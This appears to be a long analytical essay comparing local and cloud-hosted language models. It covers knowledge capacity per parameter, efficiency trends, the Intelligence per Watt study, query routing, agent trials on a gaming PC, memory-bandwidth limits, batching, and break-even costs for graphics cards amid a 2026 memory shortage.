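| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at constant size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 0.03 points |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it is consistent with the results from Li's own questions.

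The study should be read with caution. Li has said that AI agents produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that the code scored models differently from the method described in the paper. Li had also used the test to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, but correcting the problems cut the figure for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, so those estimates are unreliable.

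However, every check the researchers ran, including comparisons within a single developer's models, supported the finding that recall has not improved among models of the same size. They conclude that the densing law fails for rare facts but may still hold for skills, which is a fair reading of both studies.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage directly. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, home city, university, subject and employer, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Because the details were random, the models couldn't guess them, and the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate a 27-billion-parameter model can hold

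27 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 6.75 billion bytes, or about 7 GB.

Estimates of how much a model can store per parameter depend on the experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach with a different set-up and found about 0.8 bits.

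| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random data | 3.6 | 12 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 7 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 3.4 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 2.7 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, seen 1,000 times, then quantized to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.4 GB |

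The last row matters for local use because most people with a 24 GB card run 4-bit versions. In these experiments, quantizing to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but 4 bits reduced it by almost two thirds. The loss in practice is probably smaller, because Allen-Zhu and Li tested one older quantization method on models already filled to capacity, and newer software keeps the most sensitive parameters at higher precision.

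Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model should have room for about 7 GB, nearly four times as much, yet Qwen3.8-27B answers only about a sixth of the questions on AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test. Much of the shortfall must come from training. Rare facts appear too few times, junk text competes with them for capacity, and the same parameters must also hold grammar, reasoning and programming. Developers could still improve recall in mid-sized models by better choosing and repeating their training text, although the flat trend in Li's data suggests that they have made little progress so far.

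The limit applies to arbitrary facts that a model must recall unaided. It doesn't cap the model's skill at reasoning, and it matters less when the model can search the web or read a supplied document.

How many facts a model can store depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and their capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than that of dense models of the same total size. Li's results from real models also support this. A giant mixture-of-experts model can therefore run fairly fast and still store far more facts than a model that fits on one card. The lookup table in Qwen4 35B A3B may be an efficient way to gain some of this advantage.

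### How fast efficiency is improving

Estimates of yearly progress range from sixfold to sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate is based on frontier models and separates gains due to better software from gains due to more compute, so it measures how much the leading developers' methods have improved.

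The training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls faster when measured by catch-up, which compares the first model to reach that level with the later model that matched it using the least compute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it fell roughly 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across capability levels, and a few unusual models can shift the result considerably. In one case of fast catch-up, EXAONE 4.0 32B matched OpenAI's o1 on two exam-style tests seven months later, with about a fifteenth of the training compute if Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is right.

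The densing law measures parameters instead of compute, but training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, or to parameters squared times tokens per parameter. If the parameters needed for a given score fall elevenfold in a year while tokens per parameter rise 3.1 times, training compute falls by a factor of 11² ÷ 3.1, or about 39. That is within the range for catch-up. The figures come from different models and methods, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it suggests that they measure the same process.

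The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a known ability will become cheap. It is higher than Ho and colleagues' rate because later developers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. None of these advantages helps a developer trying to go beyond the frontier.

### Why followers tend to stay behind

Efficiency gains that all developers share raise every model's score but leave the gaps between models unchanged. Suppose a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If a leader has ten times a follower's training compute and both become six times more efficient each year, their scores rise by the same amount. The follower reaches the leader's present score after ln 10 ÷ ln 6 years, or about 15 months. If distillation triples the follower's effective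 compute, the wait falls to about eight months. It falls further if the follower's training compute also grows.

The tenfold difference is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with less compute can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models.

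There is a reasonable case that labs with fewer resources can keep up. Scarce resources push them to take risks on efficient designs, and others have adopted several of DeepSeek's. They can also copy advances quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before DeepMind had published its methods in full. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Distillation may also need little data by the standards of model training. MiniMax, for example, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

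But the leaders can do most of these things too. They read their competitors' papers, hire their researchers and have far more compute for experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also withhold their best models, which would leave followers with weaker models to distill from. Epoch's author guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

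A student model that only imitates its teacher will usually trail it, but open developers do more than imitate. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that distillation alone can't explain how close Kimi K3 is to the best American models. The narrow gap by itself is weak evidence, since good distillation would also produce one. Kimi K3.1 Pro provides stronger evidence, because it outscored every proprietary model in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranking. Moonshot must have added something of its own, probably through reinforcement learning, which lets a model improve on tasks its teachers fail.

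Dependence on a leader also can't fully explain why mid-sized models trail the frontier. Google has its own frontier models to learn from, and could in principle release a small student on the same day as its teacher. Yet Gemma 4 31B was about eight months behind the frontier when it was released. Google may have held back to protect its paid models, or it may have been unable to make a model of that size any better at the time. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models of that year were already about ten times smaller than GPT-4. Frontier developers therefore know how to fit more ability into fewer parameters, but they have a commercial reason not to release their best small models openly, and they mostly sell the results through their own data centres.

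## Trials that give local and cloud models the same work

Mid-sized models do badly on the newest benchmarks, but these test tasks such as research workflows, which few people ask a chatbot to carry out. If everyday requests are much easier, a local model might handle most of them. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about a million queries and more than 20 open models, and found that local models can answer 88.7% of single-turn queries, those with one question and one reply. The blog post *Small Is Beautiful* (2026) uses the study to support its prediction that the vast majority of inference will move to local hardware.

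For 88.7% of the queries, at least one of the models gave a correct answer. The best single local model got 71% right, compared with 80% for Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How the study worked

The researchers wanted one number for both how good a local model is and how much electricity it needs, so they defined

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw in watts.

The best local pairing of model and chip in 2025 was gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max. It succeeded on 71.3% of queries, and its accuracy per watt was 0.0042, which implies a power draw of about 171 watts. The best pairing of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card, succeeded on 23.2% at about 293 watts. Accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell 1.7-fold, which together give the 5.3-fold improvement in accuracy per watt that the study reports.

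A watt measures the rate of energy use, so a slow chip can score well per watt and still use more energy on each query. In a side test on command-line tasks, a Mac scored 3.7 times higher per watt than a server with eight Nvidia H100s running the same model, but it was 11 times slower and used nearly three times as much energy per task. The study's other measure, accuracy per joule, is the better guide to electricity bills or emissions.

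Half of the queries came from WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to ChatGPT. Most of the others came from NaturalReasoning, a research set of questions with reference answers, and the remaining 38,500 or so were multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English chat prompts, and very long inputs.

The researchers counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. This definition includes gpt-oss-120b, which needs a well-equipped workstation, as well as models that run on a phone. For chat, GPT-4o compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and a tie counted as a success for the local model. For NaturalReasoning, GPT-4o checked each answer against the reference answer.

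### What the 89% counts

| Test set | gpt-oss-120b | At least one local model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 88.9% | 97.8% | 89.5% |
| NaturalReasoning | 64.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA (exam questions) | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |
| Plain average | 71.4% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The unweighted averages across the sets match the headline figures almost exactly, so the study seems to have given each set equal weight. If so, exam questions account for half the weight in the 89% figure and prompts from real users for a quarter, although exam questions are under 4% of the queries.

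Picking the best of many models after seeing the answers also inflates the result. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so if twenty models guessed at random, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do not guess at random and tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it is large enough to put the local pool ahead of Gemini on every row. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) later worded the finding more carefully in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, referring to queries that "some local LM" can answer correctly.

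Comparing single models is fairer, and in that comparison the local model was 9 points behind. On chat it was level, and it beat GPT-5, which matched or outdid the reference answer only 81.9% of the time. Either most chat prompts are too easy to show a difference between these models, or GPT-4o is a poor judge of what users want.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in a post also called *Intelligence per Watt*, writes that local models answer 89% of everyday chat and reasoning queries as well as a frontier cloud model. That is roughly true of gpt-oss-120b on chat queries, but not of reasoning queries. Tunguz also gave 25 tasks from his work to Qwen3.8-27B on his own machine and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. Another DeepSeek model judged the results and gave both an average of 8 out of 9. The local model took 7.2 seconds per task and the cloud model took 1.1.

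For single models, the figure rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. People who quote a rise from 23% to 89% are mixing two measures. All the models date from October 2025 or earlier. Qwen3.8-27B would probably score above 71%, but today's proprietary models would also score above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80%.

Differences between subjects mostly reflect the kind of question asked. The study reports coverage above 90% for arts and media, and between 60% and 68% for architecture and engineering. But on chat queries about architecture and engineering, at least one local model succeeded 98.9% of the time, against 40.8% on reasoning questions about the same subject. For arts and media, the figures were 98.7% and 52.9%. Arts and media looks easy for local models largely because 99% of its queries were chat.

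(The reasoning figures in this breakdown are too low for the full pool of models. They average 63.0%, and gpt-oss-120b alone scored 64.9%. The contrast with chat is too large for that to explain.)

An average over queries is also a poor measure of the share of computing that could move to local models. If each of the 11 queries in 100 that no local model could answer needed ten times as much computing as each of the other 89, those 11 would account for 110 ÷ (110 + 89), or 55%, of the total. The sample also leaves out much of the heaviest work, because it excludes inputs longer than 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens), and programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 tokens.

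### Local chips against data-centre chips

Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max when both ran the same Qwen3 models. Its advantage per joule was larger, at 1.6 to 2.3 times, because it also finished sooner. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max.

Both sides handled one query at a time in these tests, which is normal for a laptop and wasteful for a data centre. When the researchers let the B200 process 64 queries together, its accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. Combining the two results for Qwen3-8B gives the data-centre chip an advantage of about 28 times:

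104.9 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 28 (both in hundred-thousandths of a correct answer per joule).

These figures cover only the chips' power use, not cooling or the rest of the machine, but a gap that wide would remain after a large correction.

### Routing 100 queries

The study then simulated a day's traffic of 80 million queries, with a router that sends each query to the smallest model able to answer it. Four small models ran on M4 Max chips, and Qwen3-235B ran in the cloud in batches of 16. A perfect router would cut energy use by 80.4%, computing by 77.3% and cost by 73.8%, compared with sending everything to the cloud. A router that was right 80% of the time would cut them by 64.3%, 61.8% and 59.0%.

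| | Cloud only | Perfect router | Router right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered locally | 0 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Queries answered in the cloud | 100 | 19.3 | 35.4 |
| Energy | 100 | 19.6 | 35.7 |
| Computing | 100 | 22.7 | 38.2 |
| Cost | 100 | 26.2 | 41.0 |

The imperfect router unnecessarily sends a fifth of the 80.7 easy queries in every 100, about 16, to the cloud, which wastes energy but doesn't make the answers worse. A real router would also send some hard queries to a small model. If it did this with a fifth of the 19.3 hard queries, about four in every 100 queries would get a worse answer. The simulation avoids this by assuming that every misrouted query ends up with the cloud model. In practice, a person or program would first have to notice the bad answer, and the local machine would already have used energy producing it.

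The energy saving also looks too large. With a perfect router, the 19.3 cloud queries should use at least 19.3 of the 19.6 units, since hard queries tend to need longer answers than average. That leaves at most 0.3 units for the 80.7 local queries, so each would use less than half a percent of a cloud query's energy. The study's measurements imply that a Mac used about 15,000 joules per query with Qwen3-8B. At that ratio, one cloud query would take around a kilowatt-hour, which is not credible.

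The same measurements imply that a B200 with 64 queries in a batch needed about 540 joules to answer with gpt-oss-120b, a better model. Storing the Mac's model at 4 bits would cut its energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, which is not nearly enough to match the B200.

The researchers attribute the savings mainly to using smaller models, not to any advantage of local hardware. A cloud provider can also use smaller models, and can batch their queries. The simulation is therefore a good argument for sending easy queries to small models, but a weak one for running those models at home.

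### Can a router tell which queries are easy?

A router has to choose a model before seeing any answers, and so far routers do this poorly. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and some, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect one, which means the best router captured only about a sixth of the possible gain.

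If a router did equally well with the local models in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study, it would raise their success rate from 71% to about 74%, well short of 89%. This is a rough guess, since the models and questions differ. The perfect-router score of 91.6 is probably also too high, because such scores benefit from lucky answers. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this the "optimizer's curse" and proposes a correction for it.

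*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods for choosing which model should answer a query and found that their performance levelled off at the same point. These routers learn which models are good in general but are poor at predicting which will succeed on a particular hard query. More training data and larger routing models added only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests letting a model start the task and using its partial work to choose the model.

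*SWE-Router* (2026) describes a coding router that gives each software problem to a weak model first, and reports lower spending on frontier models with little loss of performance. *Scrouting* (2026) points out that when the router passes a problem to the strong model, that model starts from scratch, so the weak model's work is wasted.

Another approach is to choose between the local and cloud models at every step. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a small local model works through a task and hands over only the steps it seems unsure about. The cloud model alone completed 82% of tasks. The hybrid closed over 60% of the gap between the two models while keeping 70% of steps local, and it scored 12 points higher than a router that chose a model once per task. The local models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, yet the largest nearly matched the cloud model by itself, so the tasks were probably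 too easy to show how the hybrid would perform on difficult work.

### Agents on a home computer

The most useful trial of agent work with a mid-sized model is *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026), which used 60 tasks that require tools and many steps, from analysing files to repairing software. The local model was Qwen3.8-27B, stored at about 6 bits per parameter and run on a gaming PC with an RTX 5090. The cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper also tested two hybrids. In one, the local model led and could consult the cloud model, and in the other, the cloud model led and could delegate to the local one.

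| Set-up | Tasks completed (of 60) | Complex terminal tasks (of 12) | Average minutes per task | Sensitive details sent to the cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 35 | 4 | 7.0 | 0% |
| Local model leads | 44 | 9 | 6.8 | 22% |
| Cloud model leads | 39 | 7 | 15.8 | 71% |
| Cloud only | 50 | 11 | 2.1 | 76% |

The times cover only the 29 tasks that all four set-ups completed. Repeat runs varied by up to six tasks, so the 15-task gap between local and cloud is reliable, but the order of the two hybrids is not. Nearly half of the gap came from the terminal tasks. The two models each completed five of the eight calculation tasks, and the local model completed nine of the 12 file-analysis tasks.

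A frontier model might have widened the gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash isn't one, and one version of it tied with Qwen3.8-27B on the Intelligence Index in August. But the set-up limited Qwen to writing 8,192 tokens at a time, against 384,000 for DeepSeek, and gave it a much smaller context window. Some of Qwen's failures may reflect those limits, because it gets much of its ability from reasoning at length.

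The local model did much worse when tasks shared the PC. With up to eight tasks running at once, it completed 12 and the cloud model 48, mainly because the local tasks competed for the same memory and ran out of room for their text. This would be a problem for a small office sharing the machine, but not for one person working on one task at a time.

Software written for a different model can also make a local model look worse than it is. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two popular personal-assistant programs. In one of them, OpenClaw, the score on a set of assistant tasks called PinchBench fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. After the researchers adapted the prompts, tools and settings to the small model, the score recovered to 88.4%. On GAIA, whose questions require research and tool use, the score fell from 58.0% to 19.2% and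 recovered only to 41.5%, so better software evidently cannot make up for everything a 9-billion-parameter model lacks.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, came closer, averaging 80.3% across eight benchmarks in the researchers' own software, against 83.5% for Opus 4.6. The remaining gaps were mostly in research and long customer-service tasks. Saad-Falcon and Narayan, who have an interest in local AI succeeding, conclude that local models now handle nearly all chat and simple retrieval, but that cloud models still do better on browser and coding tasks.

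Hybrids work best when a task can be split into independent parts. In Minions, an earlier project by the same group, a cloud model splits a question about a long document into small subtasks, a local model does them in parallel, and the cloud model combines the results. Minions reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. Agent tasks are harder to split because each step depends on the last. When the cloud model led in Han and colleagues' trial, it often assigned long preliminary checks to the slow local model and waited for the results. In one case, the local model spent 93.5 minutes on checks before editing the labels of an MP3 file, and the task ran out of time.

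Letting the local model lead worked better and kept most private details on the machine, but on the gaming PC, cloud fees were higher than with the cloud model alone. Perplexity uses a similar design in a product for Nvidia hardware, according to *Small Is Beautiful*. Every task starts on the user's device, and the software asks permission before sending a step to a frontier model.

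## What it costs to run a model locally or rent it

A $2,500 graphics card running Qwen3.8-27B works out cheaper than Alibaba's hosted version only if it generates text for about five hours a day for three years. Most other hosted models of that size cost about a tenth as much as Alibaba's, and the card may never pay for itself against those. Data centres can charge so little mainly because they serve many people at once.

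### The bandwidth limit

Each token a model writes depends on the one before, so a single user's tokens normally cannot share a reading of the parameters. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reads up to 1.8 TB a second, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026). A 4-bit copy of a dense 27-billion-parameter model takes about 15 GB in practice, and the card must read all of it to generate each token, so the limit is 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens a second. Long texts lower the limit because the card must also read the key-value cache for each new token. With 90,000 tokens of text, Qwen3.8-27B's cache adds 6 GB and cuts the limit to about 86 tokens a second.

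The card's processor is nearly idle in the meantime. Producing a token takes about 54 billion arithmetic operations (two per parameter), so generating 120 tokens a second takes about 6.5 trillion operations a second, and an RTX 5090 can do more than 200 trillion.

A model can exceed the speed ceiling set by memory bandwidth by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass, since each correct prediction saves a reading of the parameters. Mixtures of experts have a much higher ceiling but fall further short of it. The RTX 3090 reads about 936 GB a second, which would allow over 600 tokens a second with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits, but the owner who ran Qwen4 35B A3B on one got 123.

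### Batching

Batching reads the parameters once for many users instead of separately for each. The arithmetic still grows with the number of users, but the processor has plenty of idle capacity to handle it.

Memory runs out first, because each user needs a separate cache. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions on different hardware, agents read an average of about 27,000 tokens at each step. Caching that many tokens takes about 1.8 GB for Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the resulting limits on simultaneous users for an RTX 5090 and for an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip with 180 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

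| Chip | Agents at once | GB read per pass | Tokens per second for each agent | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1 | 17 | 107 | 107 |
| RTX 5090 | 4 | 22 | 82 | 326 |
| RTX 5090 | 8 | 29 | 62 | 494 |
| B200 | 90 | 174 | 46 | 4,100 |

Eight agents nearly fill the gaming card's 32 GB. The gaming PC in Han and colleagues' trial had even less room for its eight tasks, because it stored the same model at 6 bits.

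Processing requests in larger batches makes each token cheaper but slows every user's responses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* therefore plots each system's total output against the speed of each request. A provider can choose a point on that curve and charge accordingly, so two companies may offer the same model at different prices and speeds.

### Does local use take thirty times the resources?

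In *No, local models will not win*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke estimates that the penalty for running a model at home is about 30 times. He attributes it to batching and to data centers' better chips. He calculates that a B200 does about three times as much arithmetic per watt as an RTX 4090, an older gaming card, and has almost four times the memory bandwidth per watt.

This rough estimate is close to the 28-fold advantage per joule that Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements imply for a B200 over a Mac. In their data, however, most of the advantage comes from batching and only a small part from the better chip.

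The ceilings in the table give a similar result. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and an RTX 5090 up to 575, so a fully loaded B200 produces about 22 times as many tokens per joule as an RTX 5090 running one agent. If the RTX 5090 runs eight agents at once, the ratio falls to about five. Goedecke's figure therefore fits someone chatting with a model at home much better than a programmer running several agents in parallel.

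The data centre's advantage may soon grow. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Nvidia's newest server rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, delivers up to 5.7 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous one.

A thirtyfold difference in resources doesn't mean that prices differ thirtyfold, because cloud customers also pay for the provider's buildings, staff, idle capacity and profit, while some home users already own a suitable graphics card.

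### When a card pays for itself

The cost of running a model locally has two main parts:

local cost per million tokens = hardware price ÷ millions of tokens over its lifetime + electricity per million tokens.

A $2,500 card that generates 50 tokens a second and draws 500 watts takes 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours, to generate a million tokens. It uses 2.8 kWh of electricity, which costs $0.42 at $0.15 per kWh.

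Alibaba charges $3.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, according to Artificial Analysis. Each million tokens generated at home therefore saves $2.58, and the card pays for itself after

$2,500 ÷ $2.58 ≈ 970 million tokens.

That is about 5,400 hours of generation, or five hours a day for three years. A person who reads the answers cannot easily use that much, but agents that work unattended could.

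But $3.00 is expensive for a model this small. The median price for open models of 4 to 40 billion parameters is $0.30 per million output tokens. That is less than the home user pays for electricity, so by this calculation they lose money on every token they generate. The hosted model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is priced at $0.27 (Willison, 2026), though it is more than ten times the size of Qwen3.8-27B, which it tied with on the August Intelligence Index.

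High electricity prices can make this worse. Knoop and Holtmann put business electricity rates in Germany and Italy at up to $0.40 per kWh. At that rate, the same million tokens would cost $1.11.

Goedecke estimates that power for a home setup costs $50 to $300 a month, which is too high for a single card unless it runs almost constantly. At $0.15 per kWh, a 500-watt card costs about $55 a month running around the clock and about $11 at five hours a day, so the purchase price matters far more than the electricity.

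### The memory shortage

Graphics cards became much more expensive in 2026. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at a list price of about $2,000. In September, TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gave a similar minimum in dollars. By mid-October the card had disappeared from Nvidia's store and was selling for $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported that some resellers have asked as much as $9,500.

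Buying a cheaper card does not help much. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, found that the RTX 5080, the next card down, had doubled from its $999 list price. It also has only 16 GB of memory, too little for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

Prices have risen mainly because of a shortage of memory chips. The Next Web reported that Asus and Gigabyte raised prices across their ranges twice in 2026 and that both blamed the shortage for the first increase. Asus cancelled one customer's $4,429 order for an RTX 5090 because it could no longer supply the card at that price. Nvidia was also rumoured to be ending production of the RTX 5090 to make more AI chips for data centres. An Nvidia executive reportedly denied that the card was discontinued but said supplies were limited.

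An RTX 5090 is faster than the card in the first calculation. If it generates 100 tokens a second at 575 watts, electricity costs $0.24 per million tokens. The table shows how the price of the card changes the break-even point against Alibaba's price of $3.00.

| Price of an RTX 5090 | Tokens to break even | Hours a day for three years |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (list price) | 720 million | 1.8 |
| $5,000 (September 2026) | 1.8 billion | 4.6 |
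| $8,500 (Amazon, October 2026) | 3.1 billion | 7.8 |

Against the $0.30 median, a $5,000 card would need to run without a break for 26 years.

Because of the shortage, someone who bought an RTX 5090 at list price could now sell it for more than twice as much, so keeping it to run a model means giving up that money. A new buyer can subtract the card's eventual resale value from its purchase price when calculating the cost of running a model locally, but that value may be low if the shortage ends within three years.

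### Input tokens and the rest of the machine

A card also needs a computer to run in. In the first calculation, every extra $1,000 of hardware adds about 390 million tokens to the break-even point, or another two hours of use a day for three years. Someone who already has a suitable gaming PC has no hardware to buy, so local use is cheaper from the first day: running Qwen3.8-27B costs $0.42 per million output tokens, against Alibaba's $3.00.

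Input tokens also favour local use, because cloud providers charge for them and a home computer reads them quickly. All the input is available at the start, so the computer can process many tokens in one pass. Agents read far more than they write. In AA-AgentPerf, they write a median of only about 150 tokens after reading 27,000 input tokens, although most of that input is left over from earlier steps and already cached.

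Artificial Analysis quotes a blended price that assumes 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. For Qwen3.8-27B, this is $0.47 per million tokens, or $4.70 for a million output tokens and the nine million input tokens that accompany them. A home card that reads 1,000 new tokens a second would use about 4 cents of extra electricity to process that input. At these costs, the $2,500 card breaks even at about 590 million output tokens instead of 970 million, which takes a little over three hours of use a day.

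The comparison with the typical hosted model changes too. Alibaba's blended price implies that it charges $0.10 per million tokens for cached input, a fifth of its normal input rate. With the same discount, the median prices for the class ($0.14 for input and $0.30 for output) come to about $0.78 per million output tokens, including input. At that price, the card would save money on each token, but it would have to run nonstop for five years to pay for itself.

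The newer Qwen4 35B A3B is cheaper to run because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. At 123 tokens a second on a 350-watt RTX 3090, the card's electricity costs about $0.12 per million output tokens. The hosted price is $0.30, so recovering each $1,000 spent on hardware would take 17 months of nonstop use. Running the model locally makes much more financial sense for someone who already owns the card.

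### A server shared by many staff

An organisation can batch its employees' requests and keep the hardware busy, so it should do better than a person at home. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on a server, including an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* reports that the card originally cost about $8,000.

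The card has about the same bandwidth as an RTX 5090 but room for many more users' caches. With 20 agents running, each with 27,000 tokens of text, it can generate at most about 710 tokens a second in total. This estimate assumes 500 tokens a second for a real system and 800 watts for the whole server. If those 20 agents are busy for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, the server generates 11.4 billion tokens in three years.

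| Three years of output | Cost |
|---|---|
| Own server, with electricity | $20,800 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | $34,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $3,100 |

Owning the server saves about $4,500 a year compared with paying Alibaba, enough to pay for only a few weeks of a technician's time. If the server is busy less than about 60% of the working day, owning it saves nothing. Input tokens again make owning more attractive, because they would raise Alibaba's bill to about $54,000. But DeepSeek's model would cost less than the server even if DeepSeek gave no discount for cached input.

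Published studies are more favourable to local hardware. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) compared nine open models with five proprietary ones in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They found that a $2,000 RTX 5090 running EXAONE 4.0 32B pays for itself against GPT-5 in 2.3 months. A $30,000 pair of A100 data-centre cards running gpt-oss-120b takes about 31 months, and sixteen A100s running Kimi K2 take almost six years.

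Their formula is sound, but their inputs make local hardware look much better than it is. They count only the cards and electricity, leaving out staff, maintenance and the rest of the server. Two thirds of the tokens they price are output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. They also assume EXAONE generates 200 tokens a second at 8 bits per parameter. Memory bandwidth limits the card to 56 tokens a second for one user, so it would have to batch requests to reach 200. But the 32 GB model already fills the card's memory, leaving no room for the cache each request needs.

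The biggest problem is the choice of GPT-5 as the alternative. A company willing to use a 32-billion-parameter model could also rent one. At today's median prices for small open models, the same tokens would cost about $31 a month, so owning the card would save $16 a month after electricity. The payback period would then rise from 2.3 months to more than ten years, even at the card's old list price.

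The break-even times also assume a card running at full capacity, generating 127 million tokens a month, but Pan and colleagues apply them to small firms that use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million tokens a month, the card would take about 29 months to pay for itself compared with using GPT-5.

Knoop and Holtmann's study measured four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three kinds of gaming card, with between 4 and 256 requests at once. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of what a single user would pay on the card in the first calculation at the same electricity rate, so batching helps on cheap hardware too.

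The study concludes that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, or about 350 tokens a second around the clock. The break-even time grows in proportion as use falls, so an office that uses a million tokens a day might need ten years to break even. The estimate also relies on a January 2026 price of $2,000 for an RTX 5090.

### Cost per finished task

Customers want finished work, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they need to complete a task. On Alibaba's service, Qwen3.8-27B averages $3.53 and 27.9 minutes per task in the current Intelligence Index. The median time for open models of similar size is 16.1 minutes.

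OpenAI charges much more per token than Alibaba, but its models can cost less per task. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, three to four times Alibaba's prices for Qwen3.8-27B. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives dollar costs for Astra and several earlier models.

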